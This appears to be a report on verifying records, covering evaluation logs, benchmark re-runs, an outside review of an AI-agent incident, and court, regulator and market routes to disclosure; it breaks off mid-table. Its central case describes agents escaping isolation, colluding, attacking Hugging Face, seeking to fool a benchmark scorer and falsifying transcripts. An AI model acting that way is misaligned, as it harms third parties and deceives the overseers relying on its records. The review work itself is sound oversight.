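These measures can convince outsiders only if someone other than the developer holds a hash of the log. The developer could send the latest hash to an outside evaluator at the end of each day of testing. Since a hash doesn't reveal the transcripts, confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse. When the evaluator later receives the logs, they recalculate the hash and compare it with the one they were sent. A match rules out only changes made after the hash was sent, so a hash sent on the day of the test is much better evidence than one sent when the developer publishes its score.

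None of this shows that an entry was true when it was recorded. If a faulty scorer marks a failure as a success, the log will preserve the wrong mark. If the developer enters the wrong model version, the signature shows only that the developer entered it. A run that nobody recorded also leaves no gap in the chain.

Developers can partly address the last problem by depositing a numbered list of planned runs before the test and later accounting for each one. The evaluator still needs billing or network records to look for unlisted runs. An outside evaluator who watches or runs the test is the closest equivalent to the party agents at a polling station.

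### Running the test again

An independent re-run can partly replace the developer's logs. It gives the evaluator a complete set of their own transcripts, so they don't have to trust the developer's record. But the two scores will rarely be identical, because a model's outputs vary between runs. Chance could explain a gap of up to about 14 points with 100 runs each, or about four points with 1,000 runs each.

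The evaluator may also be testing a different model without knowing it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without changing its name or telling users. The developer should therefore identify the exact version it tested and keep it available.

Cost is another obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues decided against running Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

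Even with the right model, a different test set-up can produce a very different score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

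The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can continue. The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap, because the scores at the maximum level were 62.7% and 98.6%.

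OpenAI had already argued that the original set-up held its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company examined some of the attempts and noticed that the model was working out each game again after every move, because the harness had discarded its earlier reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation was specific enough to test, and ARC Prize's results for Astra support it.

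Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness tests different companies' models under the same conditions so that their scores can be compared, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, clearly labelled. However, the higher score depends on reasoning that ARC Prize carried from one move to the next but could not read, so ARC Prize's logs of those runs are incomplete.

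Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

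An evaluator who re-ran the test with the Standard harness and knew only about the 99.9% might wrongly accuse OpenAI of inflating its score. Someone who can't get the full logs should still ask for the settings and a list of all the runs. Without them, an evaluator who gets a lower score on the re-run can't tell whether the developer dropped failures, used a different set-up or changed the model.

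## A case from start to finish: the outside review of OpenAI's agent transcripts in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research reviewed the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August and described what they had asked for, what they received and where their methods fell short. Readers can follow the whole review, from the initial agreement through the final redactions.

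### Six days and seven questions

The reviewers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

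The agreement listed seven questions the reviewers could ask: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which could shift some of the blame to the benchmark, ExploitGym. The question is fair because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the way the task requires, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these programs.

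OpenAI also set the start and end dates. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store, which the agents later used to communicate, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account support the end date. Checking the start date was outside the review's scope.

These limits excluded two related matters that OpenAI had described publicly: its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or how good the company's investigation and planned fixes were.

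The reviewers could not search OpenAI's data systems themselves, so they had to ask staff for each dataset. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not re-run it to test explanations. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too, which may have been a sensible precaution.

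### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When the reviewers asked for more, they got about 200 further transcripts and a copy of the main board with 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the final day. Most of the entries were fragments of files. Pieced together, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the reviewers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or how much was missing.

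On 3 August the reviewers sent OpenAI a list of wider datasets that would give them more assurance, and said they were happy to go ahead without these as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need a lot more time to collect the additional data. The offer kept the review moving, but it also made it easy for OpenAI to decline the request.

During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had assembled the 285 or so transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The reviewers then measured how much this search had missed. They took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could identify the agent that wrote the message for only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages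 about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. Allowing for matches it had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI's own larger test had confirmed the reviewers' complaint, and on 12 August the company invited them back to see a more complete set. This time it selected transcripts simply by searching the ExploitGym transcripts of both models from 7 to 13 July for the address of the main message board. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the reviewers had about 1,300.

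A stated rule is better than a curated set because outsiders can work out what it omits. They can see that this search would miss an agent that used only some other board, and can ask for a second search to cover it. The first set also came from searches, but the reviewers did not learn this until their second visit. Its search terms targeted the attack, which would bias any estimate of how agents behaved. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but the share would be much higher in a set chosen for signs of intrusion, and a reader might conclude that nearly every agent that found the board joined. Such a set would also contain too little from the days before the attack, when agents were sharing ways to cheat the benchmark and developing the idea of attacking Hugging Face.

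Judging by the totals, the rule missed roughly 100 of the original 285 transcripts, so the reviewers were right to keep both sets. They had to trust OpenAI to run the search as described, which is one reason the next test was important.

### Tracing 100 messages

If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should appear in one of them, at the point where an agent wrote it. The reviewers randomly selected 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. An AI agent then searched all 1,300 transcripts for the action that produced each message.

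It found the action for 93 messages. For another six it found the likely author but not the action, and for one it found neither. (The report's own breakdown of these results adds up to 101, so one of the smaller figures must be off by one, which makes no practical difference.)

The reviewers estimated from this that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because an agent's computing environment sometimes reset to an earlier state and lost the record of what the agent had just done, and because some transcripts ended early. A separate calculation put the loss from resets at about 3–4%, which is consistent with the gap between the two estimates.

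A sample of 100 leaves more doubt than these phrases suggest. With one author missing, the best estimate of the share covered is 99%, but the share missing could be as high as about 4.7% at 95% confidence. The sample therefore supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%". For the activity itself, 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 86% to 97%. A sample of 500 would have narrowed that range to about two points either side, but would have required five times as many searches.

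Even so, the improvement from roughly 30% to about 90% is far too large for chance to explain.

The test was also better at detecting some omissions than others. An agent that wrote hundreds of messages was likely to turn up in the sample, but one that read the board and wrote little could be missing without affecting the result. Agents also communicated outside the main board, though OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through its software store. The reviewers found this estimate consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully.

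OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that held the board, so they may have been able to change it. Every deletion attempt the reviewers saw had failed, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

Both records in the test came from OpenAI. Hugging Face separately counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Drawing a sample of those actions and looking for each one in the transcripts would be a stronger test of the attack records, because OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's logs.

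### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The reviewers needed them because one of the seven questions was about the order of events.

They looked for entries that showed the real time, for instance because an agent had checked the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the entries in between by spacing them evenly. If the time was 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260, they would put entry 220 at 10:10.

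The reviewers checked the method by hiding times they knew and estimating them from the neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 attempts, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The reviewers acknowledge that this test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters. Where known times were sparse, estimates could be off by hours, the worst by about nine. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes of the true times.

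This is accurate enough to put most of the week's main events in order, but not to tell which of two agents made a discovery first if they did so a minute apart.

### An AI model as the reader

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and each of these would take a person weeks to read full-time. The reviewers therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the work. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

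The reviewers ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or deceiving people. In each search, Sol picked out the relevant passages, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up the results. The reviewers also read selected passages themselves. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the searches, the reviewers did not have time to use much of what it wrote in the final round.

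The results were often unreliable. One copy of Sol left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol's summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents they described. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second copy to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was.

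The reviewers could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, because the same model had knowingly cooperated with other agents in the attack. They noticed no specific lies, but were not confident they would have caught one. Repeating some of the searches with a model from another developer would have reduced this risk. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an openly available model on its own computers.

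Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, and the reviewers could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases.

### How far the records support the findings

The findings about scale are the most reliable. The figure of about 1,200 agents closely matches the result of a plain text search, and the number of messages comes directly from the board. The count of 700 attackers is less exact because it depends on Sol's reading of each transcript, but an error of a hundred either way would not change the conclusions much.

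The finding about motive is less certain. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder, writing before the review, had described their goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues had Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Sol tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%.

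An AI model assigned these labels, and the reviewers did not have time to check them carefully. They also thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The agents' reasoning text leaves little doubt that the scorer mattered to many of them, but any conclusion about whether it was their primary motive depends on the labels. Still, without the reasoning text, the reviewers would have had much less evidence to question the earlier explanation.

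Findings that something did not happen are even weaker. One search looked for agents that tried to warn a human about the attack. It returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine, and in all of those the agent considered giving a warning but didn't. It is reasonable to conclude that agents very rarely thought of telling anybody, but Sol may have missed other cases, so concluding that none of them tried is riskier.

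### Thirty excerpts and a statement

The agreement let the reviewers describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. The reviewers submitted six versions between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI sent back its last redactions and edits on 24 August.

The reviewers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing its intellectual property, so the reviewers paraphrased others and put them in curly brackets. They also marked places where they were unsure what the original meant. Readers can't check the paraphrases against the reasoning text, which is the main evidence about motive.

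OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the internal model, how long the transcripts were, and how often the agents' computing environments reset. The reviewers warn that they may have rounded the counts in a graph of the resets in a way they are deliberately not describing. They did not think the missing information on resets was needed to understand the incident.

In a redaction summary statement on the first page, the reviewers say that, apart from what they point out in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful because if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the reviewers mention it, they could have changed the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. However, the statement covers only what was important to the reviewers' conclusions, which were limited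 by the seven questions. Details of the model's training might be very important to someone who wanted to know why it behaved as it did.

The reviewers also had to leave the records at OpenAI's offices. They did much of the writing elsewhere and added at least one episode without being able to recheck the transcript. They could not say for certain whether the agent in that episode had carried out its plan.

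After OpenAI commented on the report, the reviewers corrected errors and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their conclusions but admit that fear of deterring future invitations influenced their judgement calls. Nobody else can tell which sentences they softened for this reason, so the report's figures deserve more weight than its tone or its praise for OpenAI.

OpenAI published its own report the same day, drawing partly on the reviewers' work. The reviewers had not seen that report beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their review, so the same-day release should not count as an endorsement.

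### Objections and a plan for fuller investigations

Most critics objected to what the review left out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it "incomplete and limited in scope". An essay on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website pointed out that the review did not examine how agents later took over part of OpenAI itself, which it called "even more concerning". Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it was "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and argued for mandatory audits.

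US Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for the logs. He complained that the company had "failed to release the logs" and had pointed him to the review, among other documents. A confidential review can thus become an excuse for keeping records closed. But the full transcripts contained working attack methods, so Casar might have done better to ask for a restricted set.

Some online commenters argued that a review is not independent if the company chooses the dates, redacts the text and decides whether to invite the reviewers again. One thought the reviewers should have withdrawn once they knew the agents' earlier activity was out of scope. Withdrawing would have drawn attention to the restrictions, but it would probably also have left the public with only OpenAI's account, since, as Platformer noted, nobody had required the company to publish as much detail as it did.

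Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They credit OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its staff with answering questions openly during a busy period. The two extra visits support this praise, because a company that only wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first 285 transcripts. The terms are a worse precedent, because another developer could copy the narrow scope and the broad right to redact, and then refuse when the reviewers asked for more.

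The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for fuller investigations. It asked AI companies to keep a systematic log of incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The table compares the access METR wanted, as The Decoder reported it, with what the reviewers got.

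| METR's proposal | The review in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, the model behind about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with most of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
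| Remove parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes (for the most thorough investigations) | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

The reviewers had no access to the main model, so they could not find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Without the training data, they also could not say how the behaviour arose or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would remove the cause. One OpenAI researcher told them that agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate, which might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily, but the reviewers could not investigate this further.

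METR did allow for narrower first investigations that would give the public basic facts quickly, and the August review is a reasonable example of one. But the longer investigation may never follow. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described the six-day review as the only outside investigation of the breach. A developer could commit to both investigations at the start and set a date for the second.

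## How access has been compelled by courts, regulators and markets

METR and Redwood Research could read only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Elsewhere, institutions have opened their records because refusing would have had serious consequences. To force disclosure, Kenya's Supreme Court issued an order and the US Congress threatened to shut Chinese companies out of American stock markets. A medicines regulator helped researchers obtain a drug company's trial reports, and European law now gives researchers a right to data from large online platforms.

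### Kenya, 2017: a court order and an adverse inference

Kenya voted on 8 August 2017. Three days later the IEBC, the election authority, declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54.3% to 44.7%, although it had not yet received the forms from all 40,883 polling stations. Odinga petitioned the Supreme Court on 18 August. He alleged that somebody had interfered with the electronic transmission of results and asked to inspect the servers that received them.

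The constitution gives the court 14 days to decide a presidential petition. On 28 August, with four days left, it granted both Odinga and Kenyatta limited access to IEBC's servers. They could read information but not change it, and IEBC did not have to reveal its software versions, according to Wanjohi's *Supreme Court Grants Raila Odinga Restricted Access to IEBC Servers* (2017). The order also covered the original results forms and several logs. The Standard's *Petition list of data NASA to access from IEBC servers* (2017) lists the records of every user and device that had logged in to the servers, and of administrators' access to the public results portal since 5 August. The court wanted a report on the forms by 5 p.m. the next day.

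The logs mattered because they could show who was in a position to change the figures after the polling stations had sent them in.

The IEBC let the parties inspect forms and gave them documents describing its systems. But it left out the list of connections through which other software could exchange data with those systems, a list that the court's experts said would have helped them work out what might have happened. It also withheld the log-in records the court had ordered. Instead it supplied a hard disk of logs it had already downloaded, which nobody could compare with the originals, and refused to say where they came from.

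IEBC blamed technical difficulties and security concerns. Security is a fair reason to deny outsiders unrestricted access to a live election system, but the court had already limited its order for that reason. Security also doesn't explain why IEBC would not identify the source of the disk.

The national form that recorded the final result had no watermark or serial number, and returning officers had not signed five of the constituency forms.

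On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days. The majority gave its reasons three weeks later, in the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Raila Amolo Odinga & Ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017). It called the access order a "golden opportunity" for IEBC to disprove the allegations. Because IEBC disobeyed the order, the court drew an adverse inference, concluding that the withheld evidence would have counted against IEBC.

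The majority inferred that either hackers or IEBC's own officials had interfered with the data, or that IEBC had bungled the transmission and could not verify its figures. It did not decide which, so the ruling did not find that Odinga had won, or even that anybody had changed the result. The majority also relied on other failings, including the declaration of a winner before all the station forms had arrived.

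Justices Jackton Ojwang and Njoki Ndung'u dissented. They held that the petitioners had not proved that irregularities affected the result, and that the voters' decision, as counted at the polling stations, should stand. Ndung'u examined disputed forms herself and found that many of the alleged defects did not exist. The dissent is partly persuasive because Kenyatta led by about 1.4 million votes and Odinga had not produced a full set of agents' forms showing a different winner. But petitioners cannot prove what happened on a server when their opponent holds the only logs. If courts ignored a refusal to release those logs, institutions would have an incentive to withhold the most damaging records.

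The 14-day limit ruled out a less drastic remedy that more time might have allowed, such as a second order for independent technicians to copy the logs.

Odinga boycotted the repeat election in October, and Kenyatta won with 98% of the vote. When new petitioners asked for records from that election, the court gave them the original results forms but refused access to the servers (Wanjohi, 2017, *Supreme Court Declines to Grant Orders for Petitioners to Access IEBC Servers*). It then upheld the result. An order for access in one case therefore does not create a general right to the same records in the next. In 2022, after IEBC had published the station forms, the court again ordered server access and found that the commission had complied (The Standard, *Judges say IEBC complied with server access orders amid Raila team concerns*).

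### Tamiflu: four years for the full trial reports

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of an influenza pandemic. Britain spent £424 million on it. One reason for the stockpiling was Kaiser and colleagues' (2003) pooled analysis of ten Roche-funded trials, which found that 0.7% of influenza patients on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on a placebo. Eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal.

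Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on that analysis. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the reviewers had not seen the trials behind it. The reviewers then asked for the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts that companies write for regulators. A journal article on a trial may run to ten pages, while the study report can run to thousands and includes the trial's original plan, the changes to it and tables of side effects.

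Roche's answer changed several times.

| Date | Roche's response |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2009 | Offered data under a confidentiality agreement whose existence the reviewers would also have had to keep secret; then declined because another group was doing a similar analysis |
| December 2009 | Promised full reports within days, but supplied only the first part of the reports on ten trials |
| 2010 to 2012 | Argued that the reviewers had enough information and that detailed assessment was the job of regulators |
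| April 2013 | Agreed to release 74 full reports, with redactions |
| By autumn 2013 | Delivered 77 |

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, had refused to give other researchers the trial reports on two weight-loss drugs. In 2010 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, criticised that refusal, and the agency adopted a more open policy. In 2011 it gave the Tamiflu reviewers parts of many trial reports, but it did not hold complete copies itself.

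Roche handed over the rest after a long public campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal *BMJ*, without an order from any regulator or court. The agency's disclosures probably helped, because companies struggle to justify keeping a type of document secret once a regulator has started releasing it.

The reviewers published their results in April 2014. Their formal analysis of oseltamivir used 20 trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, symptoms first eased 16.8 hours sooner with the drug, after 6.3 days instead of 7. The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions (estimated difference 0.15 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.78 to 0.91). The drug seemed to prevent one case of pneumonia for every 100 people treated, but this result relied on unverified diagnoses and was not significant in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The drug caused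 nausea in about one in 28 adults and vomiting in about one in 22.

Roche rejected the conclusions, objecting that the reviewers had left out most of the 77 trials and all the evidence from ordinary medical practice. Muthuri and colleagues (2014), in a study Roche had helped to fund, examined more than 29,000 hospital patients in the 2009 pandemic and found that drugs of this type were associated with 19% lower odds of death. Those patients were much sicker than the people in most of the trials, so the study addressed a different question. It was also observational, so the patients who got the drugs may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

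Dobson and colleagues (2015), also funded indirectly by Roche, then pooled data on individual patients from nine of the company's trials. Among people with laboratory-confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on a placebo. The Cochrane team had counted everybody who received the drug, because doctors often prescribe it without a test. It also argued that the drug might affect the antibody tests used to confirm infection, which would make the infected groups hard to compare. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials, counted only infected patients and, like the Cochrane team, found no significant reduction in admissions. This favours the team's view on admissions, although hospital stays were so rare in the trials that a small benefit remains possible.

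Access changed what people could argue about, though it did not end the argument about the drug. In 2009 outsiders could only ask whether the Kaiser analysis was trustworthy. By 2015 rival researchers were disputing which patients to count, and anyone could check their reasoning because the reviewers had posted the study reports online.

The EMA went further in October 2014 by adopting a policy of publishing clinical reports without waiting for a request. The policy covered applications from January 2015, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. Companies may propose redactions, which the agency can reject, and the policy does not yet provide data on individual patients. The agency stopped most publication in December 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in stages from September 2023. Access to records therefore also depends on the regulator having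 enough staff to process them.

Two drug companies, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health, sued to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing their reports to people who had requested them. They argued that such documents should be presumed confidential. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in 2018, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the decision in January 2020. A company must now identify the sensitive passages and explain specifically how releasing them would cause harm. An adviser to the Court of Justice had recommended presuming the reports confidential, partly because a competitor might use one to win approval for its own product in another country. That risk is real, but a company can raise it about particular passages without keeping the whole report secret.

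### Chinese auditors: the threat of losing a stock market

A company's published accounts are aggregates too. An auditor checks them by testing individual transactions and records this work in working papers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those papers for listed companies. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities cited sovereignty and state secrets to prevent the PCAOB from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong.

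Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, months after the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee admitted to inventing sales. The act requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to decide whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting auditors. If the board finds that it does for three years in a row, the act bars companies that use those auditors from US markets, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*. The board made its first such finding about China and Hong Kong in December 2021.

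The Act puts pressure on a government through companies that may have done nothing wrong, which is unfair to those whose auditors would gladly open their files. But the board could not fine the Chinese government, and the government did stand to lose if those companies lost their listings.

In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. The Americans said it allowed the board to choose any firm and any audit, see complete working papers, keep what it needed and question staff directly. The Chinese account emphasized more the role of Chinese officials, who would pass on the documents and take part in interviews. The agreement also provided for view-only access to certain details, such as personal information.

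The two descriptions of the agreement differed, so the board tested it by inspecting KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It chose the firms without consulting the Chinese government, according to TMTPost. Its inspectors saw complete papers and interviewed the staff involved. On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its earlier finding.

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said that the access was possible only because of the leverage the Act had created (PCAOB, 2022). The board has an interest in praising a law that increased its power, but the timing supports her. The threat of delisting produced full access in two years, after more than a decade of negotiation had failed to do so.

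In reports the board published in May 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they examined and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion; the company's accounts may still be accurate. The board selects audits partly by risk, so seven out of eight is not an estimate of the deficiency rate for Chinese audits in general. Williams said the results resembled those of first inspections in other countries.

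In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Staff at two PwC firms had shared answers to internal training tests, and the third firm had issued a false audit report.

According to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two in December 2022, and the board must still issue a new finding if a government obstructs it. The board issued none against China in 2023 or 2024. The threat of a ban therefore seems to have lasted beyond the first inspections, although continued access depends on relations between the US and Chinese governments.

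The threat of exclusion from a market works only on companies that want to stay in it, and some chose to leave. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They cited reasons such as the cost of a listing, but leaving also meant that the board could not inspect their auditors' papers.

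### Article 40: a right to data from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission decides which services qualify. It designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*.

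Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts, likes and follower counts. Researchers need it in bulk because nobody can copy millions of posts by hand. They don't have to work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and ask only for what they need to study "systemic risks", which include threats to elections. The platform decides each request, so it can delay research it dislikes.

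Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. It came fully into effect in October 2025 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). Applicants must also belong to a research organization and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A national regulator vets the application and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

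The October 2025 rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what they can request.

### The Commission's case against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests for data. X's terms also barred researchers from collecting public data themselves. Marsh and Seiling point out that the access in dispute was equivalent to a product X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. X would therefore have had trouble arguing that the data was too sensitive to release.

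In February 2026, X and its owner, Elon Musk, asked the EU's General Court to overturn the fine, as reported in The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine*. The US government has since announced it will support them, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

X meanwhile proposed to process applications faster, provide public data for free and let eligible researchers collect it automatically. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, followed by an independent audit, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, largely because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission responded by clarifying several points and promising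 close monitoring. The regulators' objection matters because a weak audit would leave outsiders relying on X's own account of whether it had started to comply.

### Two lawsuits over election data

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, asked X for its public data to study possible manipulation before Germany's election in February 2025. X refused. Rather than wait for the Commission, DRI sued with the help of GFF, a German civil liberties group.

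The Berlin Regional Court first ordered X to provide the data. When DRI asked for a penalty payment, X filed an objection and challenged several judges for bias, succeeding against one, according to GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference*. By then the election was over and the request had lapsed. In May 2025 the court confirmed that DRI could sue in Berlin, but held that the request had not been urgent enough because DRI had waited too long to go to court.

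DRI prepared its next request with that ruling in mind. On 5 November 2025 it asked for six months of data around Hungary's election in April 2026, and set X strict deadlines. X refused on 12 December, and DRI sued five days later. A different judge at the same court dismissed the case on 23 December, ruling that Berlin had no jurisdiction over a company based in Ireland. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) ordered X to provide the data until 30 June, with no limit on quantity.

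X argued that DRI should have sued in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The court replied that blocking research in Berlin could cause harm there, so DRI could sue at home. X also argued that only individual people could be researchers, and that DRI was "an activist organisation with political objectives". The court found nothing in the Act to exclude organizations or people with political aims. This reading is sensible, since the Act requires independence from commercial interests, and anyone judging the findings can see a researcher's political views. X called DRI's data protection measures inadequate too, without specifying what was wrong with them, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), an account by DRI and its lawyers.

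The court refused DRI's request to threaten X with fines in advance, because German law does not allow that for this kind of order. If X disobeyed, DRI would have to return to court to seek penalty payments. The order took effect immediately, less than eight weeks before the vote, and X could not appeal against it. However, DRI had wanted to collect data from 1 January, and posts that users or X had deleted by mid-February might be permanently lost. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, writing in March, did not report how much data X had supplied.

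Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling. Peers noted in October 2026 that EU case law had still not settled whether private parties can enforce the Act in court. The Berlin judge declined to ask the EU's Court of Justice where researchers can sue, because an answer would have come too late for the election.

### Comparing the four

| Means | Time taken | Who can use it | Cost of refusing | Who sees the records |
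|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order with adverse inference (Kenya) | 14 days from petition to ruling | Parties to the case | Loss of the disputed result | Parties and the court's experts |
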